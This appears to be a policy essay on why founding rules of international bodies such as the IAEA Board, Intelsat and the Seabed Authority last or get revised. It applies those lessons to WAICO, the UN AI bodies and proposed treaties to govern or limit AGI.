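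Australia is a better test. It mines uranium but has never had a nuclear power plant, yet it has a designated seat and South Korea, with more than twenty power reactors, does not. This is largely because Australia only has to be the most advanced member in South East Asia and the Pacific, while South Korea shares the Far East with Japan and China. Fischer thought in 1997 that Indonesia might eventually challenge Australia, but it has not taken the seat. The procedure also helps sitting members, because the outgoing Board, which includes them, chooses the next designated members without an agreed measure of how advanced each country is.

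The regions have also caused most of the trouble over elected seats. Their shares have not changed since 1973, and disputes about them took up most of the negotiations from 1977 to 1999. Disagreement over which region Israel belonged in led to the 90 percent requirement, and because the groups control who joins them, some members had no path to the Board. Better-drawn regions would not have ended the competition for seats, because the Board has grown much more slowly than the agency's membership. The Board could seat 38 percent of members in 1957 and can seat 19 percent now. Designated members take 13 of the 35 seats, which leaves 22 for the other 168 countries.

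The Board has still adapted better than the Security Council. Japan and India had designated seats from the start and Germany has had one since the 1970s, but all three have failed to obtain permanent seats on the Council. The criterion may not be the main reason for this difference. No Board member has a veto, so a new member takes less away from the existing ones, and no state can block an amendment alone.

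The history of the supplier seats supports this. The Statute named Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, just as the UN Charter names the permanent five, yet members removed the four names after sixteen years. The supplier seats were worth less than permanent seats on the Security Council, and the four countries could not veto the amendment that abolished them.

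## Founding designs that were revised, and how

Other organizations have changed founding rules that mattered more to powerful states than the IAEA's supplier seats did. Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, replaced its voting rules within nine years. Governments rewrote the rules of the International Seabed Authority before it opened. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, allow a narrower kind of change, in which members can tighten technical limits without a round of ratifications.

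### Intelsat's scheduled renegotiation

In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realized they lacked the technology, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States wanted to start quickly, and it got an early agreement on favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them later.

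The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964. It gave each member votes equal to its quota, which was also its share of the costs. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) lists quotas of 61.0 percent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Most decisions required a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone.

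Fourteen kinds of decision, including the budget and the choice of satellites, needed at least 12.5 points on top of the votes of the largest member, the United States. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. On certain urgent matters, 8.5 points were enough if the governing committee had not agreed within 60 days.

States that joined later could together hold no more than 17 percent, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 percent (0.83 × 61.0).

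The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. But the interim agreement would stay in force until another replaced it, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed.

### What the other members used as leverage

American officials nevertheless expected to lose their veto. Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), a set of State Department position papers, judged that permanent arrangements with an American veto were "not obtainable" because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. A group of European countries had demanded that the largest members be unable to block or impose a decision, whether alone or in groups of two or three. The papers advised against giving up the veto for nothing and suggested trading it for a guarantee that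 COMSAT would remain the system's manager for some years.

The other members had the advantage of numbers. According to COMSAT's chronology, Intelsat had grown to 68 countries by the time the conference opened in February 1969. American officials planned to give each country one vote at the conference because they expected their partners to resent weighted voting and see it as proof that the United States meant to dominate. The officials also wanted Intelsat to look open to the whole world, so reluctant members could gain leverage by withholding their participation.

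Europe could also threaten to build its own satellites. When American officials met to prepare for the conference, a European regional system was the only substantive item on the agenda, according to the memorandum *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968). By then, France and West Germany were planning their own satellite, Symphonie. The threat was limited because Europe still depended on American rockets, and the United States eventually launched Symphonie only on condition that it stay experimental. But the United States wanted European help with its space programme after Apollo. In a letter that the State Department has published, an American official looked for a way to get that help while keeping Intelsat strong.

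The Intelsat talks took 27 months. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), the chief American negotiator recalled that Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises. The United States had wanted a single global system, but it accepted regional ones. A country planning a separate system had to consult Intelsat, whose Assembly would find whether the plan would do Intelsat significant economic harm, but the finding was only a recommendation.

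The permanent INTELSAT agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. It changed the basis of voting as well as the shares (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981).

| Rule | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0% at first, never below 50.6% | At most 40%, whatever its use of the system |
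| Basis of votes | Quotas listed in an annex, reduced for newcomers | Each member's share of use, recalculated regularly |
| Important decisions | Largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Smallest group including the United States that can block them | The United States alone | The United States and three other governors |
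| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT under contract for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |

The Europeans got the voting formula they had asked for, under which three governors could neither pass nor block a measure. The United States may have lost less by the change than it seemed to. According to the 1968 papers, it would almost always be able to find two or more other members unwilling to overrule it. COMSAT's managers also knew that other countries' use of the system would grow faster than America's, so the American share would fall anyway.

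The new agreement needed the support of two-thirds of the parties to the interim one, or 54 of 80, and those states had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could still have blocked the agreement and kept the old rules. Its consent is evidence against the inherited-privilege explanation, under which reforms that shrink a privilege should fail. The continuing-power explanation fits better, because the other members had become more numerous and less dependent since 1964. The scheduled conference saved them from having to win a vote to reopen the treaty, though it was not the source of their strength.

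Accepting regional systems had lasting effects. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, describes how a single global agency gave way to several organizations because each new use of satellites brought political interests that one agency could not accommodate. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

### Seabed rules rewritten before they took effect

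The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The United States voted against the Convention, and most other industrialized countries declined to ratify it. They objected to limits on production, compulsory transfer of technology, and a duty to help finance the Authority's own mining company. They also feared that developing countries would outvote them.

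One of their objections was to a rule that made revision easier. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference was to review the whole system. If it had not reached agreement after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind everyone once three-quarters had ratified them. A mining country could therefore join on one set of terms and later be bound by different ones. Daßler and colleagues expect states to demand a veto or a right to leave as protection against this risk.

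By November 1993, sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all were developing countries. They faced the prospect of an Authority without the largest economies' money or mining technology, while several industrialized states had already agreed among themselves to avoid overlapping claims. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks since 1990, and these led to an agreement that the General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

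The new agreement replaced many of the Convention's seabed rules, although governments called it an agreement on implementing them. Governments could not have used the ordinary procedure for amending those rules, because it ran through the Authority's Council, which did not exist yet. The new agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with the Convention, and any state that joins the Convention now accepts both. States that had already ratified the Convention could use a simplified procedure, under which their silence counted as consent if they had signed the new agreement.

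The 1994 agreement kept one vote per member but divided the 36-seat Council into chambers. Major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters each have a chamber of four, and developing countries elected under the remaining categories form another. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision needs two-thirds of the members voting and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three consumers or three investors can therefore block a measure that all the other members support.

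Governments also dropped the production limits, the compulsory transfer of technology and the duty to finance the mining company's first site. They cancelled the review conference with its three-quarters rule. Any decision with financial consequences now needs a recommendation from a new finance committee, on which the five largest contributors have seats until the Authority can pay for itself.

The agreement also guarantees a seat among the consumers to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, on 16 November 1994. That state is the United States, which would keep the right to the seat even if another economy overtook it. The United States has never been able to use the seat because it has not joined.

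The revision brought in Germany, Japan, France, China, Russia and Britain, which all joined between 1994 and 1997, but not the United States. The American government signed the 1994 agreement and sent it and the original convention to the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds vote. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) suggests that the Authority lost the United States because it lacked weighted voting. That explanation is doubtful, because the American government signed the agreement without weighted voting, and the chambers gave industrialized countries much of the same protection. Opponents in the Senate also objected in principle to an international body licensing and taxing American companies.

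In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, including for areas outside national waters. A guaranteed seat is worth less to a state that believes it can mine without one.

The case supports the continuing-power explanation in one respect. States outside the treaty had no formal right to block it, but they won a revision because the organization needed them. However, better terms can still fail to secure a state's participation, even when its own government negotiated them.

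### The Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required cuts in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The negotiators knew the science was changing quickly, so they included an adjustment procedure. Parties can tighten the limits and bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already on the Protocol's lists without asking any parliament to ratify the change. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment normally binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

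The parties soon used the procedure to make large changes. The original treaty would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. They have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, without a vote, though the possibility of a vote may have discouraged countries from holding out.

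Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. In October 2016, parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. It took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022. The Protocol therefore lets parties quickly decide how strictly to apply an obligation they have already accepted, but each state still decides for itself whether to accept a new one.

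The 1990 London Amendment changed the voting rule for adjustments. The 1987 text had required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured industrialized countries. The amendment replaced that condition with the separate majorities of developing and developed countries. It also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the transition, run by a committee with equal numbers from each group. China and India had stayed out of the Protocol until then. Their consumption was small but could have grown enough to undo everyone else's cuts, so industrialized countries had good reason to offer them both funding and more voting power.

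### Silence as consent in shipping treaties

Before the 1970s, an amendment to the main treaty on safety at sea could take effect only after two-thirds of the treaty's parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none took effect. Few governments opposed them, but most had not completed the paperwork, much like the IAEA members that have never acted on the 1999 amendment.

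A new maritime safety convention in 1974 reversed the default for changes to its technical rules, so that parties accept a change unless they object. Two-thirds of the parties voting in an IMO committee can adopt a change and set a deadline for objections. The change then takes effect unless, by that date, objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A state that objects in time is not bound. Lawyers call this procedure tacit acceptance, and the IMO's treaties on pollution and collisions use versions of it.

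Governments that are indifferent to a change therefore no longer delay it, and a minority can block it only if its members care enough to object. The fleet condition also protects the states that would bear most of the cost, since a few states with large shipping registers can stop a change that most members accept.

Tacit acceptance has become harder to use as the amendments it covers have become more expensive. In 2025 IMO members prepared to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions as an amendment to a pollution treaty's technical annex. The United States opposed the charge and wanted it to require explicit acceptance. In October members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. States that tolerate tacit acceptance for rules on lifeboats and fire doors may object to it for measures that can move billions of dollars.

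### The case for temporary rules, and the objection

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who helped create the rational-design theory, developed the argument for temporary agreements in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). States often know that they will gain from cooperating but not how the gains will be divided. A limited term, followed by a planned renegotiation, reduces the risk that a state will be permanently bound to an unfavorable division.

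Suppose two states each expect a treaty to bring them 50 units a year, but a new technology could change this to 90 for one and 10 for the other, and nobody knows which state would gain. A state that could not accept 10 units a year indefinitely would refuse a permanent treaty. If the two agree to restore an even split after ten years, neither can lose more than 40 units a year from the change, or 400 in all. Signing then makes sense if this protection is worth more than the cost of renegotiating. Koremenos also argues that members need time to learn whether a disappointing result comes from the treaty itself or from temporary bad luck. If these causes are hard to tell apart, the treaty's first term should be longer.

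The objection to temporary rules is that states invest less in them and spend the interval preparing to bargain over their replacements. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that the longer states expect to live with an agreement, the more they gain by holding out for better terms. A short first agreement is therefore easier to reach, but states may postpone the hard bargaining until they negotiate the permanent one.

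Governments settled Intelsat's interim terms by consensus at a small conference, then needed 27 months to agree on permanent ones. In the interval, the United States came to see its veto as something to trade, and nearly every member asked at some point for a larger share. But there is little sign that the uncertainty held back the work. The first satellite went into service in 1965, and the network reached global coverage in July 1969, while the permanent rules were still unsettled.

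One reason may be that the founders left the voting rules open but protected members' investments, which the 1964 agreement required any permanent arrangement to safeguard. COMSAT and the foreign telephone administrations could therefore pay for satellites without knowing how many votes they would have in 1973. This answers the objection only where members' contributions are easy to value and return. A country that destroys weapons or closes a research programme cannot so easily recover what it gave up if it dislikes the next agreement.

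The two-state example also assumes that renegotiation will restore the even split. The state receiving 90 would rather keep the old terms, and it can if they continue until everyone agrees on new ones. Review clauses have the same weakness. The IMF's regular quota reviews and the NPT's decision after 25 years failed to redistribute privileges as critics had hoped. If the old terms expire, the favoured state has a reason to compromise, but the members may lose the whole agreement. Intelsat's founders avoided that risk by letting the old terms continue, and the revision succeeded because the United States had other reasons to accept it.

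### What the revisions had in common

The table includes only the adjustment procedure for the Montreal Protocol, and not its 1990 amendment.

| Case | What members can change, or did change | Procedure | A state that objects | Did it move votes or privileges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Voting, management and the ban on separate systems | Scheduled conference, then a new treaty | Could decline to join the new treaty; the United States could also have blocked it | Yes |
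| Seabed Authority | Voting, finance and mining terms | Second treaty before the first took effect | Could decline to join the new treaty | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Limits and dates for listed chemicals | Consensus, or a vote with two separate majorities | Bound unless it leaves | No |
| IMO tacit acceptance | Technical rules | Committee vote, then silence counts as consent | Not bound if it objects in time | No |

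In three of the four cases, governments avoided amending an old text under its original rules. Intelsat's members replaced their treaty, the seabed negotiators wrote a second one, and shipping governments put tacit acceptance into a new convention because amendments to the old one had stalled. The fourth case, the London Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, needed only twenty ratifications to take effect and bound only the states that ratified it. Intelsat was the only case in which a single state, the United States, could have stopped the change by refusing to ratify it.

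Timing probably helped too. Governments revised the Montreal voting rule after three years and Intelsat's after nine. The Seabed Authority had no staff, budget or regional offices in 1994, so nobody had yet built a career or a coalition around its original rules. At the WHO, by contrast, the Pan American bureau had strengthened its position before the constitution took effect. These revisions succeeded, but governments have also failed to revise young institutions. Acting early improves the chances only if the states that benefit from the existing rules need something from the others.

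States' need for one another's cooperation is clearest in the cases where voting power shifted. The United States wanted Intelsat to be universal, the developing countries wanted the Seabed Authority to have money, and the industrialized countries wanted China and India to give up harmful chemicals. The states that gave way also won concessions. For example, COMSAT kept its management contract, and the developing countries kept the principle that the deep seabed belongs to humanity as a whole.

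### Can a technical procedure move votes?

Neither the Montreal adjustments nor tacit acceptance has redistributed votes or special rights. Montreal's parties needed a ratified amendment to change their voting rule. The IMO uses tacit acceptance to amend its technical treaties but not its own constitution. In 1993 its members adopted an amendment to enlarge the governing Council from 32 seats to 40, but it took effect only in November 2002, after two-thirds of them had formally accepted it.

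States seem to accept quick procedures for revising rules partly because these procedures cannot change matters such as a state's seat or veto. A government can roughly predict the cost of a stricter limit on a listed chemical. If the same vote could take away its seat or veto, it would have to worry about every later decision, and would probably insist from the start that changes be ratified.

Voting shares can still change without a new treaty if the founders tie them to a measure that changes by itself. In 1973, Intelsat tied each member's share to its use of the satellites, and by the 1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter as traffic elsewhere grew. These changes did not need members' consent, as they would at the IMF. The European Union now uses population in a similar way. Forethought notes that governments negotiated the voting weights in the Treaty of Nice, whereas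 the later Lisbon Treaty requires most decisions to have the support of states with 65 percent of the EU's population.

Intelsat's formula had two advantages that other organizations may lack. Members could measure use by counting circuits, so they did not have to agree on the meaning of a term as vague as the IAEA's "most advanced". Votes also came with a duty to supply capital, so a member whose share fell got money back. Even so, the formula could take effect only after the United States agreed to give up its guaranteed majority, which took a conference and a new treaty.

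## The founding rules of the first international AI bodies

Governments changed the rules of Intelsat and the Seabed Authority while both organizations were new. The first international AI bodies are at that stage now. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. A third body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has its own treaty, which 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

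### WAICO's founders and tasks

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and China hosted the signing a year later. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

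SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* names 37 of the countries involved. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

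According to a commentary by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organization is meant to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help governments build expertise, and align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras mentions no power to inspect AI developers or punish violations, though he thinks WAICO could produce binding principles without another treaty.

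### How many votes a decision needs

The agreement sets up a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Under Article 7, two-thirds of all members must be present for the Council to decide anything. The Council must first seek consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

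With 29 members, the quorum is 20. If only 20 attend and all vote, a decision needs 14 votes, which is less than half of the membership. (Magliveras gives 13, but 13 of 20 is only 65 percent.) Abstentions can lower the number further, because "present and voting" normally excludes members that abstain. The table assumes nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if every member attends | Votes that defeat a proposal if every member attends |
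|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras describes no veto or weighted votes in WAICO, so China has less formal power there than in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where its share of the votes lets it block the most important decisions alone. In WAICO, an objecting state can prevent consensus, but it needs allies to defeat the vote that follows.

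### Starting with three members

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, Казаков reported on 18 November in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). One more ratification would bring the agreement into force, unless another signatory has already ratified it.

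A low threshold avoids the long wait for ratifications that hurt the WHO, but it could leave the first decisions to very few states. If WAICO starts with China, Russia and one other member, the quorum will be two. If the Council fails to reach consensus on a proposal, any two members, including China and Russia, will be able to pass it over the third's objection.

Magliveras warns that one vote could pass a decision in a Council of three. That could happen only if a single member voted and at least one other attended but abstained. If two members attend and both vote, they must agree.

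The first members will have a lot to decide. The agreement does not specify the powers of the Council's chairperson, and Magliveras expects the Council to settle them in its rules of procedure. Those rules could also determine when members have made "every effort" to reach consensus, and so how quickly a majority may force a vote. The Council must adopt financial regulations and decide how much each member pays. The Secretariat also needs staff, and SESEC reported after the July signings that the organization was still settling its leadership.

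Such decisions could be much easier to make than to reverse. Suppose two of the first three members adopt staff rules that let governments lend officials to the Secretariat at their own expense, which favours governments that can afford it. Once WAICO has 38 members, 25 of them might want to end the practice. If the other 13 voted to keep it, the rule would stay, because 25 of 38 is just under the two-thirds needed to change it. This could happen without any state having a veto, and officials who owed their posts to the rule would have reason to defend it.

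The first members have a reason for restraint, because China says it wants more countries to join and signatories that dislike the early rules can delay ratifying. Those signatories have less leverage if China is content to run WAICO as a small organization.

### Money, entry and exit

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, uses to divide its costs. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Paying more does not bring more votes, so economic growth will not lead to disputes over voting shares like those at the IMF, and a large contributor that wants more influence has to seek it in other ways.

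One possible way is voluntary funding. Under Article 9, WAICO may accept money from governments, companies, individuals and other organizations, and may earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's purposes. Even with equal votes in the Council, members may have little say over projects that a few donors finance, as with the WHO's donor-funded population programme.

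Membership is open to all states, but the Council approves applications. In a Council of 38 with everyone voting, 13 members could keep an applicant out. A Council of three could admit an applicant with two votes. The early members will therefore influence who joins later, as the regional groups at the IAEA have influenced who can sit on its Board.

A member may leave WAICO by giving at least a year's written notice, though it still has to pay what it owes. A small state cannot block a WAICO policy it dislikes, so the exit clause fits Daßler and colleagues' finding that such clauses are more common where members lack a veto.

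### The amendment rule

Commentators have paid little attention to how members can change the agreement. The digital policy website Digital Watch has published the text, and SESEC lists that text among its sources, but neither SESEC nor Magliveras describes the amendment procedure. Readers cannot infer the threshold for amendments from Magliveras's account of voting in the Council, because many treaties set a higher threshold for amendments than for ordinary decisions.

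How hard the treaty is to amend depends largely on whether an amendment needs only a Council vote or also domestic ratification, and on whether the threshold rises with membership. If two-thirds of all members had to ratify, an organization of three would need two ratifications and one of 38 would need 26. Governments that never ratified would count against the amendment, as they have at the IAEA since 1999. The first three members would therefore have an opportunity to correct the treaty that later members would not.

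### The two UN bodies

The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025) is the Russian text of resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. It contains the terms of reference for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. World leaders had decided a year earlier, in the Pact for the Future, to create the Panel. The Dialogue, in which governments discuss AI policy, held its first session in July 2026.

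Unlike a treaty, an Assembly resolution takes effect without ratification. The Assembly can revise what it has created by adopting another resolution, which requires a majority of the members voting, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats the matter as an important question. The permanent members of the Security Council have no veto.

| | WAICO | UN Panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Treaty | General Assembly resolution |
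| Start | After three ratifications | After the Assembly's vote |
| States that vote on its rules | Those that join | All 193 UN members |
| How ordinary rules change | Consensus, or two-thirds of the Council members voting | A new resolution |
| What an objecting state can do | Withdraw with a year's notice | Decline to take part, or seek a new resolution |

The resolution's rules are easy to revise but decide little, so leaving them open to a vote carries little risk for states. The resolution does not oblige governments to regulate AI, and Magliveras argues that neither body can produce binding law.

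The Assembly already returned to the subject in November 2026, when its Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, backed a Russian draft resolution on the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026). All UN members sit on the committee, including those that have stayed out of WAICO.

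However, resolutions that are easy to change can still last. The Assembly's 1998 resolution on enlarging the Security Council is still in force after 28 years. The AI bodies' terms of reference could last too, if enough members come to depend on them or if no alternative can win a majority.

### What is likely to last

WAICO's headquarters is among the features least likely to change. The agreement places it in Shanghai, so moving it would probably require an amendment. Moving it would also become harder each year as staff settle there and nearby universities and companies build ties with the Secretariat, a form of path dependence that requires no vote. The host government also gains regular contact with the organization's officials, which Article 7 neither grants nor limits.

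The absence of the United States and its allies may also have lasting effects. States that stay out cannot vote on the first rules of procedure or the first technical standards. If they apply later, they will need the approval of members that have already adapted to them. Industrialized countries that stayed out of the Seabed Authority won new rules, but WAICO may need the absent states less. Its main tasks are training and access to technology, and China can provide much of both. WAICO would need the absent states more if members wanted it to set safety rules for AI developers everywhere.

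The lists of observers, the working groups and the annual priorities should be easier to change, because the Council can decide on them without amending the treaty. The same is true of the contribution scale, although countries that would pay more under a new scale could try to gather a third of the votes against it. The membership list will change as signatories ratify and other countries apply.

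### The case for WAICO and the case against

Supporters of WAICO argue that developing countries have had too little influence over AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, says these countries are seriously under-represented and that governance is fragmented and falling behind the technology. China's foreign ministry promises a focus on practical cooperation with the Global South. China has an interest in presenting its own project this way, but the complaint about representation does not depend on China's motives. WAICO gives Togo the same vote as China and, as a treaty organization, can have a permanent staff and budget.

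Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues for a stronger organization than the one Magliveras describes in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Companies can deploy an AI system across borders within seconds, Huang argues, so national rules leave gaps and encourage developers to move to the least strict country. In Huang's view, an organization in which states have equal votes could set binding safety standards without letting the most technologically advanced countries dominate. Huang also wants compliance monitoring, a fund for technology transfer and a shared pool of computing power, and suggests a framework treaty to which states would add obligations through later protocols.

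The critics' main concern is China's dominance. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and suggests that it is taking over a role the UN should have filled. He thinks that if few signatories ratify, some members may leave and the organization's future will be in doubt. SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities. It compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and asks whether members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards.

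WAICO's voting rules address only part of this criticism. They name no privileged states, so reformers would not have to take a veto or a reserved seat away from China. But a government that relies on Chinese technology or training may hesitate to vote against China, even with an equal vote. Under the continuing-power explanation, this influence would fade if members found other suppliers. But if China gains control over senior appointments and procedure in the first years, its influence could outlast its lead as a supplier. The clearest sign that equal votes matter would be the Council adopting a decision that China opposed, especially on the budget, staffing or technical standards.

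## What lasting founding rules imply for the design of an AI body

WAICO appears to have no power to stop anyone from training an AI model. Members of a body with that power would care much more about who votes and who can change the rules. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new bodies, leaves open whether they should decide by consensus or by majority, and how they should update their mandates. Several later drafts give conflicting answers. They rarely test those answers against the history of the IMF or the Security Council, so most of the comparisons with those organizations are inferences, not arguments made in the drafts.

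### Settling votes before founding anything

One response to lasting privileges is to settle votes, special rights and the amendment threshold before the organization is founded. Until then, no state has a veto to lose and no office has built up allies. Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter* gives this some support, describing the Security Council veto as close to inevitable but France's inclusion among the permanent members as highly contingent. If so, France has had a veto for eighty years because of a decision that could easily have gone the other way.

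According to the note, the United States and Britain also did most of the work on the Charter, and most of that work came before the San Francisco conference. A government that waited for a formal conference on an AI treaty might likewise find that others had already made the main choices.

Governments can prepare early without settling everything before they start. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to have measures ready for rapid adoption. But they warn against delay, because AI chips may spread and their supply chain may become less concentrated, which would make any limits harder to monitor.

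More time may not produce better rules. Harry Dexter White's staff began work on the IMF quotas fifteen months before Bretton Woods, but the quotas still followed Roosevelt's ranking of the wartime allies. Careful preparation probably helps most with choices that no powerful state insists on. More preparation would not have removed the veto, but it might have changed which states received one.

### An interim body with an end date

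Founders who cannot tell which rules will suit them later can agree on temporary ones. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States and eight allies would found a joint project to build AGI, and members would need the project's approval for their own very large training runs. The draft treaty is explicitly interim, and members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever came first.

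Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it governed the world in practice. It also argues that nobody knows how to design a good world government, and that people would design a better one after more thought and with AGI's help.

Each member's share of the votes would equal its equity, or ownership share, in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that comply with the project's rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale, including to companies. An amendment would need two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could block any amendment. The nine founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to pass one.

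The United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. Companies could buy equity but could not vote with it. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the count left out their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, which would be enough. Forethought's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text omits that condition.

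The timing is a more serious problem. By the time Intelsat's members renegotiated, the other members had become more numerous and less dependent on the United States. The partners in an AGI project could be in the opposite position, because the deadline could fall up to five years after AGI is developed, when the country with the most control over it might need them less than ever. Forethought's safeguards against an American takeover are mainly technical. The leaders of every founding member could shut down the project's data centres. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights. If these safeguards worked, they might give the partners more leverage in a renegotiation than the deadline would.

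An end date also matters because Forethought wants fixed voting weights, which it concedes could eventually become very disproportionate. It wants them fixed because, after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, for example with digital citizens, and would gain power if votes followed population.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes an expiry clause for a different kind of agreement, in which NATO members and China cap the computing power used to train a model. During the agreement's five-year term, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

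Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defined when its purpose would be fulfilled and it would end. An expiry date is at least unambiguous, and it has precedents. But AI developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend five years preparing for a larger effort, and lobbyists could focus their efforts on the approaching date. An expiry date would also tie disputes over votes to disputes over the cap, because a state that wanted more votes could threaten to let the cap expire unless it got them.

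### Lasting privileges for the leading AI states

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that appoints the head of a technical body, sets the budget and approves surprise inspections. Both countries would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. An amendment would take effect once the Council agreed, without ratification by anyone else. The Council could ignore amendments recommended by other parties.

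The best argument for this is that no limit would work without both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With an agreement that only these two countries followed, others might take a couple of years to catch up. They also argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve changes.

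Existing security agreements offer a partial precedent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five of them and concluded that such agreements often give extra power to technically advanced states while also trying to represent different regions. The IAEA Board does both, but a Council of two would represent only technically advanced states.

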